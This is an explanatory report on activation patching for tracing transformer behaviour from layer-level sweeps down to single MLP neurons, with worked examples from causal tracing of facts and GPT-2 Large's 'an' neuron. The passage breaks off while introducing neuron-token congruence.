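# Tracing a Transformer's Behaviour from Layers to Individual MLP Neurons

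## What an MLP neuron is and what a patch measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and looks at how the output changes. In language models, researchers have patched whole layers, attention heads and, at the smallest scale, single neurons, of which a large model has hundreds of thousands. The technique is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

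This report covers transformers, the architecture used by nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. Much of the computation between the input and the logits is addition, so it makes sense to ask what one neuron contributes.

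### The transformer as a running sum

At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and of up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It begins as the embedding e, a vector that the model has learned for the token (GPT-2 adds another for the token's position). Each layer then adds two things to it. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at its own position. With r_l for the stream after layer l:

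r_l = r_(l−1) + attn_l + mlp_l

After the last layer, L, the stream is therefore

r_L = e + attn_1 + mlp_1 + … + attn_L + mlp_L

A layer can remove a vector already in the residual stream only by adding that vector's negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this.

The value of r_L at the last position is the final vector. The model normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary:

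logit(t) = u_t · norm(r_L)

Normalisation brings the vector to a standard size, and in GPT-2 it also subtracts the mean of the entries. Each attention and MLP block normalises its own input the same way. Normalisation is the one complication in treating the vector as a sum, because the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so a large addition anywhere shrinks everything else a little. If the factor is held fixed, the whole step is linear. The difference between two logits is then the dot product of the final vector with a single direction, u_right − u_wrong. Because the final vector is a sum, this difference splits into one term for each component that added to it.

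### One output vector per neuron

An MLP block consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function φ between them. With x for the normalised stream at the block's input:

MLP(x) = W_out·φ(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

The function φ acts on each entry separately. The simplest choice is max(0, z), which sets negative numbers to zero; GPT-2 has a smoothed relative of it called GELU. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, who study neurons that affect the prediction of rare words, define a neuron as one entry of the hidden vector φ(W_in·x + b_in). That is the usual meaning of "MLP neuron". Neuron i has input weights (row i of W_in) and output weights (column i of W_out), and the matrix formula comes apart into

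n_i = φ(w_in,i · x + b_i)

MLP(x) = n_1·w_out,1 + n_2·w_out,2 + … + b_out

An MLP neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, applies φ to get its activation n_i, and adds its output weights, scaled by n_i, to the stream. The output weights are fixed after training, so what the neuron adds varies only in scale.

Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP:

MLP(x) = W_down·(SiLU(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x))

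Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function of z, again a smoothed max(0, z). A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of the two resulting values. This product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weights instead of adding them. W_down replaces W_out, and the block's output is still a sum of one vector per neuron. The activation should be read after the multiplication and before W_down.

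The results depend on where in the MLP block neurons are read. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the block's output vector as "neurons", according to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. When they used the hidden activations instead, on a test of subject–verb agreement, they needed about a hundredth as many units to reproduce the model's behaviour. Their tentative explanation is that φ acts on each hidden entry separately, which encourages training to align meaningful quantities with single entries. In theory, the residual stream has no such preferred entries, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, single coordinates of the stream are less arbitrary than that, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*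 tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

A single MLP also typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension, so their output vectors must overlap. Nobody can tell from the final vector alone which neurons produced it, so finding them requires intervening on the activations themselves.

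Each n_i depends only on x and the neuron's own weights, not on any other neuron in the block. If a researcher replaces n_i with another value n_i′, every other neuron in that layer therefore keeps its activation, and the block's output changes by exactly (n_i′ − n_i)·w_out,i. This also holds across token positions, because the layer's attention block has already run or, in models that run the two blocks in parallel, takes no input from the MLP.

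The effects of two neighbouring neurons on the output do not necessarily add up, because both neurons change the residual stream that later layers receive, and those layers are nonlinear.

### Clean and corrupted runs

A patching experiment needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, it is "The Colosseum is in", which the model should continue with "Rome". The corrupted prompt is as similar as possible but does not produce that behaviour, for instance "The Louvre is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and reads the logits. The researcher then repeats the process for the next component.

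A patching experiment can detect only components that behave differently on the two prompts. Both sentences above are in English, and both are completed by the location of a landmark. A component that recognises English does the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model depends on it. If the second prompt had been "Il Colosseo è dentro", the experiment would have located the components that handle language and might have missed those that handle the landmark.

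The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". A component that raises the logits of all city names equally does not change it. Probabilities are harder to interpret because they depend exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda remark that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because the model favours the wrong token in the corrupted run. A patch that merely damages the computation will lower that token's logit and so raise the difference as if it had restored something, which is why it helps to look at the two logits separately.

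To compare results across prompts, researchers put the logit difference (LD) on a scale where the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Recovery is negative if a patch makes the output worse than it was in the corrupted run, and it can exceed 100% if the patch leaves out components that normally work against the right answer.

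Patching can go in either direction, and the two directions test different things. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the behaviour survives without the clean ones.

Ablation does without a second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, a value with no particular meaning for most neurons. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which removes what is special about the neuron's response to this prompt and leaves its usual contribution in place. For a neuron in the last layer Liu and colleagues write the effect on the final vector as

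new final vector = old final vector + (mean of n_i − n_i)·w_out,i

and there the calculation ends, apart from normalisation and unembedding. For a neuron further down, later layers receive the altered stream and respond to it. The average also depends on the dataset. Liu and colleagues took theirs over 25,088 tokens of general web text, and a set of prompts built for one task could give quite another value.

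### A model with two neurons

A very small model can show how denoising and noising differ. The model has no normalisation. It has a neuron A with activation a, and a neuron B in a later layer with activation b. B takes input from A and another input, x, from elsewhere in the model, such as an attention head.

b = max(0, 1.5a + x − 2)

logit difference = 0.5a + b

On the clean prompt a is 2 and x is 1. On the corrupted prompt both are 0. Everything else follows from the two formulas:

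| Run | a | x | b | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted, with clean x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean b | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean, with corrupted a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with corrupted x | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, with corrupted b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denoising a recovers 67% of the logit difference, while denoising x recovers 0%. But corrupting x in the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, so a third of the behaviour depends on x. Denoising x has no effect because B outputs nothing until its input sum exceeds 2, and x contributes only 1. Once a has raised the sum above 2, x's contribution adds 1 to the output.

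The rows "corrupted, with clean a" and "clean, with corrupted x" describe the same state of the model, with a at 2, x at 0 and a logit difference of 2. Denoising compares this state with the corrupted run, which gives a gain of 2 from restoring a. Noising compares it with the clean run, which gives a loss of 1 from corrupting x. Both figures are correct, but no single number describes x's contribution, because x adds 0 to the logit difference when a is corrupted and 1 when a is clean.

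Heimersheim and Nanda describe the extreme cases as logic gates. If a component fires only when both inputs are present (an AND gate), denoising either input alone has no effect, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If one input is enough (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one changes nothing because the other is still enough. They expect AND-like structures where one component depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structures where the model has backups. The toy model is mostly an AND gate, but not a pure one, because A also connects directly to the output.

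In the row for clean b, patching B alone recovers 67%, as much as patching A, even though a and x both stay corrupted. This is because B's clean activation was computed from clean inputs and so already includes their effects. High recovery for a late neuron is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour originates there.

The effect of mean ablation usually falls between that of leaving a neuron alone and that of noising it. If the mean of a over the dataset is 1, mean-ablating a in the clean run sets b to 0.5 and leaves a logit difference of 1, whereas noising a leaves 0.

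The toy model also illustrates two meanings of "the effect of a neuron". If the researcher patches the clean value of a into the corrupted run and lets b change in response, the logit difference rises by 2, which is A's total effect. If the researcher instead holds b at its corrupted value of 0, the logit difference rises by only 1, from the 0.5a term. This is A's direct effect, and the other 1 comes from the change in b. An ordinary patch measures the total effect because every later component can change in response. For a neuron in the last layer's MLP, the two effects are the same because only normalisation and unembedding come later.

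### Where the method comes from

Swapping single units of a language model between two inputs goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which borrowed its framework from the statistics of medical trials. If a drug causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them also affects the illness, mediation analysis measures how much of the drug's effect on the illness comes through the aspirin. In the study, a neuron takes the aspirin's place and the outcome is gender bias in GPT-2. For example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is about 13. Vig and colleagues then kept "nurse" in the prompt but set one neuron at that position to the value it takes for "man". They repeated this kind of swap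 over 2,873 prompts made from 17 templates and 169 professions.

In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of the neurons together matched the effect of patching all of them. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of the residual stream, either in the embedding or in a layer's output, so the result does not directly measure how many MLP neurons a behaviour needs. More than half of the selected 4% were in the embedding and the first layer.

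Their terms for effects also differ from those above. Their "indirect effect" of a neuron is the change when that neuron alone takes its new value and the rest of the model responds. In the toy model, this is called the neuron's total effect. Their "total effect" is the change from swapping the word itself, and their "direct effect" is what remains of that change when the neuron keeps its old value.

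Vig and colleagues also added up the effects of patching each neuron singly and got 4.0, against 112.3 for patching them all at once, and concluded that neurons work synergistically. Some of that gap comes from their measure, which is the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. Such a ratio is the exponential of a logit difference, so adding to the logit difference multiplies the ratio. If two neurons each add 1 to the logit difference and do not interact, either one alone multiplies the ratio by 2.7, an effect of 1.7. Both together multiply it by 7.4, an effect of 6.4, which is nearly double the 3.4 obtained by adding their separate effects. Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold under other measures of bias too, and neurons probably do interact in a model with so many thresholds, but the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 is a poor measure of how much.

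Two years later, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the same reasoning to whole layers, restoring clean states one by one in a run with a scrambled subject. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) combined both steps. It patched the layers of GPT-2 Large to find the one that mattered for choosing "an" over "a", then patched that layer's MLP neurons one at a time. Gradient-based estimates have since greatly reduced the computation needed for the search, because they score every neuron without a separate run for each.

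## Finding the layer that matters

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each. Patching every neuron at every position of a ten-token prompt would take about three million runs of the model, while patching every MLP block at every position takes 480. Researchers therefore look for the layer first. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend that patching in general start with large components and subdivide only the ones that matter.

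### Building the prompt pair

A patch copies an activation from a position in one run to the same position in the other, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. If the tokeniser splits one landmark's name into three pieces and the other's into two, every later word shifts by one position, and the patch puts the vector for one word in the place of a different word. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) matches the prompts in each pair by token count and by the kind of thing they name. For example, it pairs "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with the same sentence about Bill Gates. Each prompt has one clear answer, "German" for Merkel and "English" for Gates, and the logit difference is taken between these two tokens. The model must also answer the clean prompt correctly, because otherwise there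 is no behaviour to restore.

Ideally only one word changes, because the experiment traces everything that differs between the prompts. Which word to change is a real decision. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt this sentence, among them:

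| First two names | Third name | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | John | Mary | (clean prompt) |
| John, Mary | Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| Mary, John | Mary | John | The answer, which is still the second name |
| Alice, Bob | Alice | Bob | Every name, but not the pattern |
| John, Mary | Alice | None | No name appears twice |

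Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified three attention heads, the "name movers", that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed only the third name and missed most of these heads. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of patching they tried found all three heads. Patching with a single pair can therefore miss components central to the behaviour, so the sweep is worth running with more than one.

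### Replacing a word or adding noise

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This method needs no second prompt, so it works on any sentence and there are no token counts to match.

The method used to corrupt the prompt has a large effect on the result. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They got a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak nearly vanished when they replaced the subject with another. Across the settings they tried, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

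Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, and the name movers provide some evidence for this. On clean prompts, these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing a name keeps this pattern but swaps the two names' roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. They then restored a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers, which recovered 104% of the logit difference after a replacement but only 49% after noise.

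Part of the gap may have a less worrying cause, which is that noise removes more of what the model knows about the subject than replacement does. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so swapping them leaves much of that information in place. Noise removes it too, which leaves more for a restored MLP output to recover. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave the sharper peak. They still recommend replacement wherever a suitable second prompt exists, because it gives the model the kind of input it saw in training. Results with noise are also sensitive to its strength. At a third of their usual level, Meng and colleagues found the damage too small to trace anything.

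### Choosing the metric

The choice between probability and logit difference can change which layer or position looks decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example using GPT-2 Medium and the location of the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, the probability of the right answer jumps while the logit difference rises modestly. The rank of the right answer jumps earlier, around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of its last competitors. Depending on the metric, a reader could conclude that the model finds the answer around layer 15 or layer 17.

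The choice of metric can also change which token positions appear to matter most. Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effect of MLP patches at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens. Under token replacement, the last token had 4.33 times the effect when they measured probability and 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when they measured the logit difference.

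Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the third name, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could hardly lower it further. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. One head that earlier work had identified as harmful scored −0.022, so they missed it. They found it when they used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

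The logit difference is the better default for these reasons. Once the model has run, calculating several metrics takes little extra compute, and any disagreement between them about which layer matters is a reason to be cautious.

### Sweeping the model

After choosing a pair and a metric, the researcher patches the residual stream r_l, the attention output attn_l and the MLP output mlp_l at every layer and position.

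Some results of the residual sweep are certain in advance. If the prompts differ in one token, restoring the residual stream at that token before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so recovery is 100%. Recovery is also 100% at the last position after the last layer, because the model computes the logits from the stream there. In between, the effect moves from the changed token to the last position, and it moves in the layers where attention carries the information across.

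A restored stream includes everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so only the change in recovery from one layer to the next is informative. Patching mlp_l restores a single block's addition, so the MLP sweep is used to choose a layer for neuron-level work. Most sweeps use denoising, which would miss an input like x in the two-neuron model, so it makes sense to repeat the MLP sweep with noising.

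### The causal tracing of facts

Meng and colleagues ran the best-known sweep of this kind. They used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran each with ten draws of noise on the subject. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, about half the loss, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, around layer 32.

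They also restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer no longer had any effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference. They concluded that the MLP blocks in the middle layers read the subject's name and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The traces looked similar in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), though the peak fell in different layers, and early attention had more influence in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

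The best location varies between facts, and averaging obscures this. Restoring MLP outputs at the best fixed location brought the average probability to 15.0%. Choosing the best location separately for each fact brought it to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. Some of that difference comes from picking the maximum of many noisy values, but the facts do differ. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last one. Someone tracing a particular behaviour should look at the individual prompts before averaging.

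### Single layers and windows

Each MLP figure above covers a window of ten neighbouring layers. Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP outputs at a time because restoring one generally had a negligible effect, and they plotted each result at the middle of its window. Their MLP peak at layer 17 therefore represents layers 13 to 22, which together hold 64,000 neurons.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching a window of MLP layers together has a larger effect than the sum of patching each layer alone. They compared the peak effect of the joint patch with the peak of the summed effects over the same layers. In the original setting, which used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Probability exaggerates joint effects, but they typically found an excess of at least 20%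 with the other metric and corruption too. The layers in a window may do something together that none can do alone. A joint patch also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, which a single-layer patch cannot do.

Windows thus make localisation look sharper than it is. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the effects are too small to see. Small effects remain common, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restores windows because of them, as Meng and colleagues did. For neuron-level work, weak single-layer effects are themselves informative, because they suggest that the neurons that matter lie in several layers.

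### The logit lens

The logit lens is a cheaper way of looking inside the model. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there:

logit_l(t) = u_t · norm(r_l)

One run gives the logit difference after every layer, without a second prompt. The layer where it jumps the most may not be the one that patching identifies as producing the answer.

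In the two-neuron model on the clean prompt, the lens gives a logit difference of 1 after A and 3 after B, so it attributes 1 to A and 2 to B. Noising reverses the order, since corrupting a lowers the logit difference by 3 and corrupting b lowers it by 2. The orders differ because the lens measures direct effects while noising measures total effects.

Token position is another reason for disagreement. A lens at the last token can't show what an MLP block does at the subject until attention copies the result over. In GPT-2 XL, this would put the jump well after the MLP peak. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguished two kinds of component in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by patching individual connections. Some attention heads and MLP blocks changed the logits directly. Other MLP blocks, which the paper identifies as the ones that look up the fact, acted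 mainly through those components. A lens would largely miss these lookup blocks and credit the components that changed the logits directly.

Patching misses a component that raises "Rome" equally on both prompts, though the lens detects it. The lens also relies on intermediate layers already writing the answer in the directions that the unembedding uses, but training fits the unembedding only to the stream after the last layer. A flat lens curve may therefore mean that the answer is there in another form. Patching identifies the layers that the answer depends on, which may not be the layers where the lens shows it becoming readable.

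### Does the peak layer store the fact?

Meng and colleagues then developed ROME, a method that edits the output weight matrix of one MLP block so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. It worked well in the layers that tracing had suggested, and many readers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect, using five-layer windows, and the success of a ROME edit at each of nine layers. If tracing locates the stored fact, edits should work better where the effect is larger. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most others it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding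 the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits at the usual layers also worked for many facts whose tracing effect peaked elsewhere.

ROME's success score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. That cannot be the only reason tracing explained so little, because Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, and erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. It did best when the edited model had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, the task most like tracing itself.

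Their own reading is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the activations carry information about the fact, and an edit at another layer can override that information. Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation. In their experiments the subject's representation had to pass through several layers before the model could give the answer, so an edit may succeed at any necessary step. (They also find that models have spare routes to the same fact.)

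*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) casts doubt on editing as a test of where a behaviour is located. A standard method had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as encoding truthfulness, and optimised edits to these heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did. Optimised edits to 16 random heads often did the same, and five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were sufficient on their own. If a successful edit is possible almost anywhere, it does not confirm a proposed location. By the same argument, a mismatch with editing results is not enough to reject one.

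Guo and colleagues defend a more limited use of localisation. They confirm that edits guided by causal tracing often do no better than updating the whole model. But edits confined to the MLP blocks they identified as retrieving the fact were more robust when they asked the question as multiple choice or retrained the model on some of the old answers. This suggests that the choice of layer can matter for editing if the method used to find it uses more than the final output.

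Given the objection, someone tracing neurons can't conclude from the patch that the fact is stored in the peak layer's weights. The patch still shows that the answer depends on a difference in that layer's activations at that position.

### What carries over to newer models

The middle-layer peak was found in GPT-2 XL and a few models of its time. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found the early MLP peak in the GPT and Llama families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention had the larger effect. Their evidence is mixed, since holding those attention layers at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect, and they had to zero the outputs of five layers at once to see a clear reduction. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also reports an early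 attention effect in Qwen, but early MLP blocks had the largest effect in all four models traced.

Even among MLP layers, the location of the peak varies. *Moir* (2026) finds it at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in OLMo2-7B, and in Qwen3 it shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Wording affects the location just as much. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location gave peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier peaks for a rule given as a formula or a description than for an instance of the rule.

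Recent work still sweeps across layers and focuses on the subject's last token, but it repeats the measurement for each model and often selects a range of layers instead of one. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces Gemma-2-2B to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing, and also compares how well edits work in eight candidate ranges. Corrupting inputs with noise remains common in research on editing facts, though Heimersheim and Nanda noted in 2024 that it had become rare elsewhere.

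### Before opening the layer

A peak at the first MLP block is weak evidence of task-specific computation. Zhang and Nanda point out that this block strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task. It inflated the first three points in their plots, because a five-layer window centred on any of the first three layers includes it. The usual explanation is that the block acts as an extension of the embedding. In GPT-J, where each layer's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, the first MLP block receives only the token's embedding, so its output at each position depends only on the token there. In GPT-2, it also receives the position and the output of one attention block, but the token still accounts for much of its input. Later layers can use the embedding and this output together as the representation of the word. If the two prompts differ in a word, patching the first MLP block at that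 position restores part of the word's identity, so nearly any behaviour that depends on the word will recover to some extent. A simple check is to run the same sweep on an unrelated task with the same changed word.

A peak in a later layer is a better place to look for neurons, but its height does not show how many neurons produce it. Patching the whole block adds up the changes from all its neurons. One neuron that raises the logit difference by 3 and 3,000 neurons that raise it by 0.001 each can give the same sum, in which case every later layer responds identically. In GPT-2 Large, the search for what makes the model choose "an" over "a" led to a single neuron, but nobody could have predicted that from the layer sweep alone.

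## Patching the neurons of one layer one at a time

GPT-2 generates one token at a time, so it produces "a" or "an" before the noun. Miller and Neo studied how it selects between them. Their study is a convenient worked example of neuron-level patching because a single neuron accounted for half of the effect.

### The prompts and the layer

Miller and Neo had trouble finding a prompt for which GPT-2 would predict " an" (the space is part of the token), so they switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, with 5,120 MLP neurons in each. Their clean prompt is "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which GPT-2 Large gives " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, continuations such as "picked up" were more likely. The corrupted prompt replaces "apple" with "lemon", which changes the top prediction to " a". The logit difference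 is therefore the logit of " an" minus that of " a".

Small models of other families are no better at this, so the behaviour has to be traced in a larger model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the obvious continuation is "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

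On the clean prompt, the logit lens shows " a" gaining over " an" through the first 30 layers. Miller and Neo suppose that this is because these layers determine that an article is needed, and " a" is the more common one. The logit difference then jumps towards " an" after the MLP block of layer 31.

The MLP blocks of layers 0 and 31 stood out in the layer sweep. Layer 0 matters in GPT-2 for almost any task in which a word changes, so it was set aside. Among the attention blocks, layer 26 had a marked effect at the last position, which suggests that information about the apple arrives there. Restoring the MLP output of layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference.

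That figure can be low even though the lens shows the layer making the whole switch from " a" to " an", because the lens is applied only to the clean run, while recovery measures the gap between two runs. Suppose the clean run ends with a logit difference of 1 and the corrupted run with −2. If a block adds 1.5 in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted one, the clean run would favour " a" without it. Restoring the block in the corrupted run raises the logit difference only to −0.5, which closes half the gap. The rest of the gap must come from elsewhere in the model. Miller and Neo guessed that the MLP block of layer 33 adds to " a" in the corrupted run, and that patching layer 31 hardly changes this.

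### The neuron loop

The next step repeats the layer experiment for each neuron in layer 31. In pseudocode, with L for the layer and P for the token positions to patch:

```
run the model on the clean prompt
    save hidden[L] as clean_hidden       # after the nonlinearity, before W_out
    LD_clean = logit(" an") - logit(" a")

run the model on the corrupted prompt
    LD_corrupted = logit(" an") - logit(" a")

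for i in 0 .. 5119:
    run the model on the corrupted prompt, but in layer L
        set hidden[L][P, i] = clean_hidden[P, i]
    LD_patched = logit(" an") - logit(" a")
    recovery[i] = (LD_patched - LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean - LD_corrupted)

sort the neurons by recovery
```

The loop takes 5,120 runs for one layer and 184,320 for all 36, plus the two initial runs. A program can shorten each patched run. For layer 31, it can store the corrupted run's residual stream after that layer, add the change in the neuron's activation times its output weights, and compute only layers 32 to 35. Across all layers, this saves about half the computation.

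Few people had tried this when Miller and Neo did it. Their study began as a 48-hour hackathon entry titled *We Discovered An Neuron*, which Neo submitted as clementneo. Neel Nanda, one of the judges, wrote that he had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons and was surprised that it worked. Vig and colleagues had patched single coordinates of the residual stream in 2020, but those are not MLP neurons. In 2022, a member of an AI safety discussion group informally adapted Meng and colleagues' tracing code to single MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. After making a couple of hundred plots, this person described two patterns: a narrow band of neurons running through many layers, and a large group within one layer. These patterns are hard to judge because, as this person acknowledged, nobody else had checked the code.

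### What the neuron's 50% implies

In layer 31, patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer recovered 49%. Patching the other 5,119 neurons along with neuron 892 therefore gave no further recovery.

A small total effect does not mean that each neuron has little effect. If 50 neurons each added one percentage point and 51 each took one away, the total would be minus one point. The individual scores from the loop show whether large effects of opposite sign are cancelling. A near-zero score still does not show that a neuron is inactive, because it may be equally active on both prompts or may raise " a" and " an" together.

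The 50% is a total effect, so it includes both the effect that reaches the logits directly and the effect that passes through later layers. Nanda asked how large each part is, but the published study does not separate them.

These results all come from denoising, so they don't show how much the clean run would lose without the neuron. The hackathon version negated the neuron's activation to switch it off. Nanda objected that GELU never outputs strongly negative values, so negating a large activation gives the rest of the model a value it never normally receives, and this may break things for that reason alone. He recommended replacing the activation with its mean or with a value from another input. He found the patching results the most convincing part of the entry.

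### Activation against prediction

A result from one prompt pair may apply only to that pair, so Miller and Neo looked at the neuron's activity in ordinary text. They began with Neuroscope, Nanda's website that lists the passages on which each neuron is most active. Neuron 892 was most active where the next token was " an".

Since the site shows only the top 20 examples, they also ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a varied collection of text. They sorted the neuron's activations into bins 0.2 wide. For each bin, they calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction:

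share = (times " an" was the top prediction) / (number of activations in the bin)

The share of cases in which " an" was the top prediction rose somewhat noisily with the neuron's activation, until " an" was almost always the top prediction at activations above about 10. According to the paper, the noise may arise because other parts of the model also promote " an", or because whatever raises the " an" logit also raises others.

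The graph shows how often the model predicts " an" when neuron 892 is strongly active, but not how often the neuron is active when the model predicts " an". If another mechanism produced half of those predictions while the neuron was inactive, the right-hand end of the graph could look the same. The correlation also doesn't show that the neuron causes the prediction, since the curve would also rise if the neuron only reflected a computation done elsewhere. The evidence for a causal role still comes from patching the neuron on a single pair of prompts.

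The same run showed why a suitable prompt had been so hard to find. The token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text, but the model made it the top prediction only about 1,500 times. Miller and Neo describe this as systematic under-prediction. Even a model with accurate probabilities would show some shortfall, because " a" is more likely before most nouns, and a token with a 30% chance is not the top prediction when another has 40%.

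### Output weights and token embeddings

The other check uses no text at all. When neuron i adds its output weights to the residual stream, scaled by its activation n_i, its direct contribution to the logit of token t is, apart from normalisation,

n_i · (w_out,i · u_t)

The dot product in brackets is fixed after training. Miller and Neo call it the neuron's congruence with the token. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens, so u_t is also the embedding of t.

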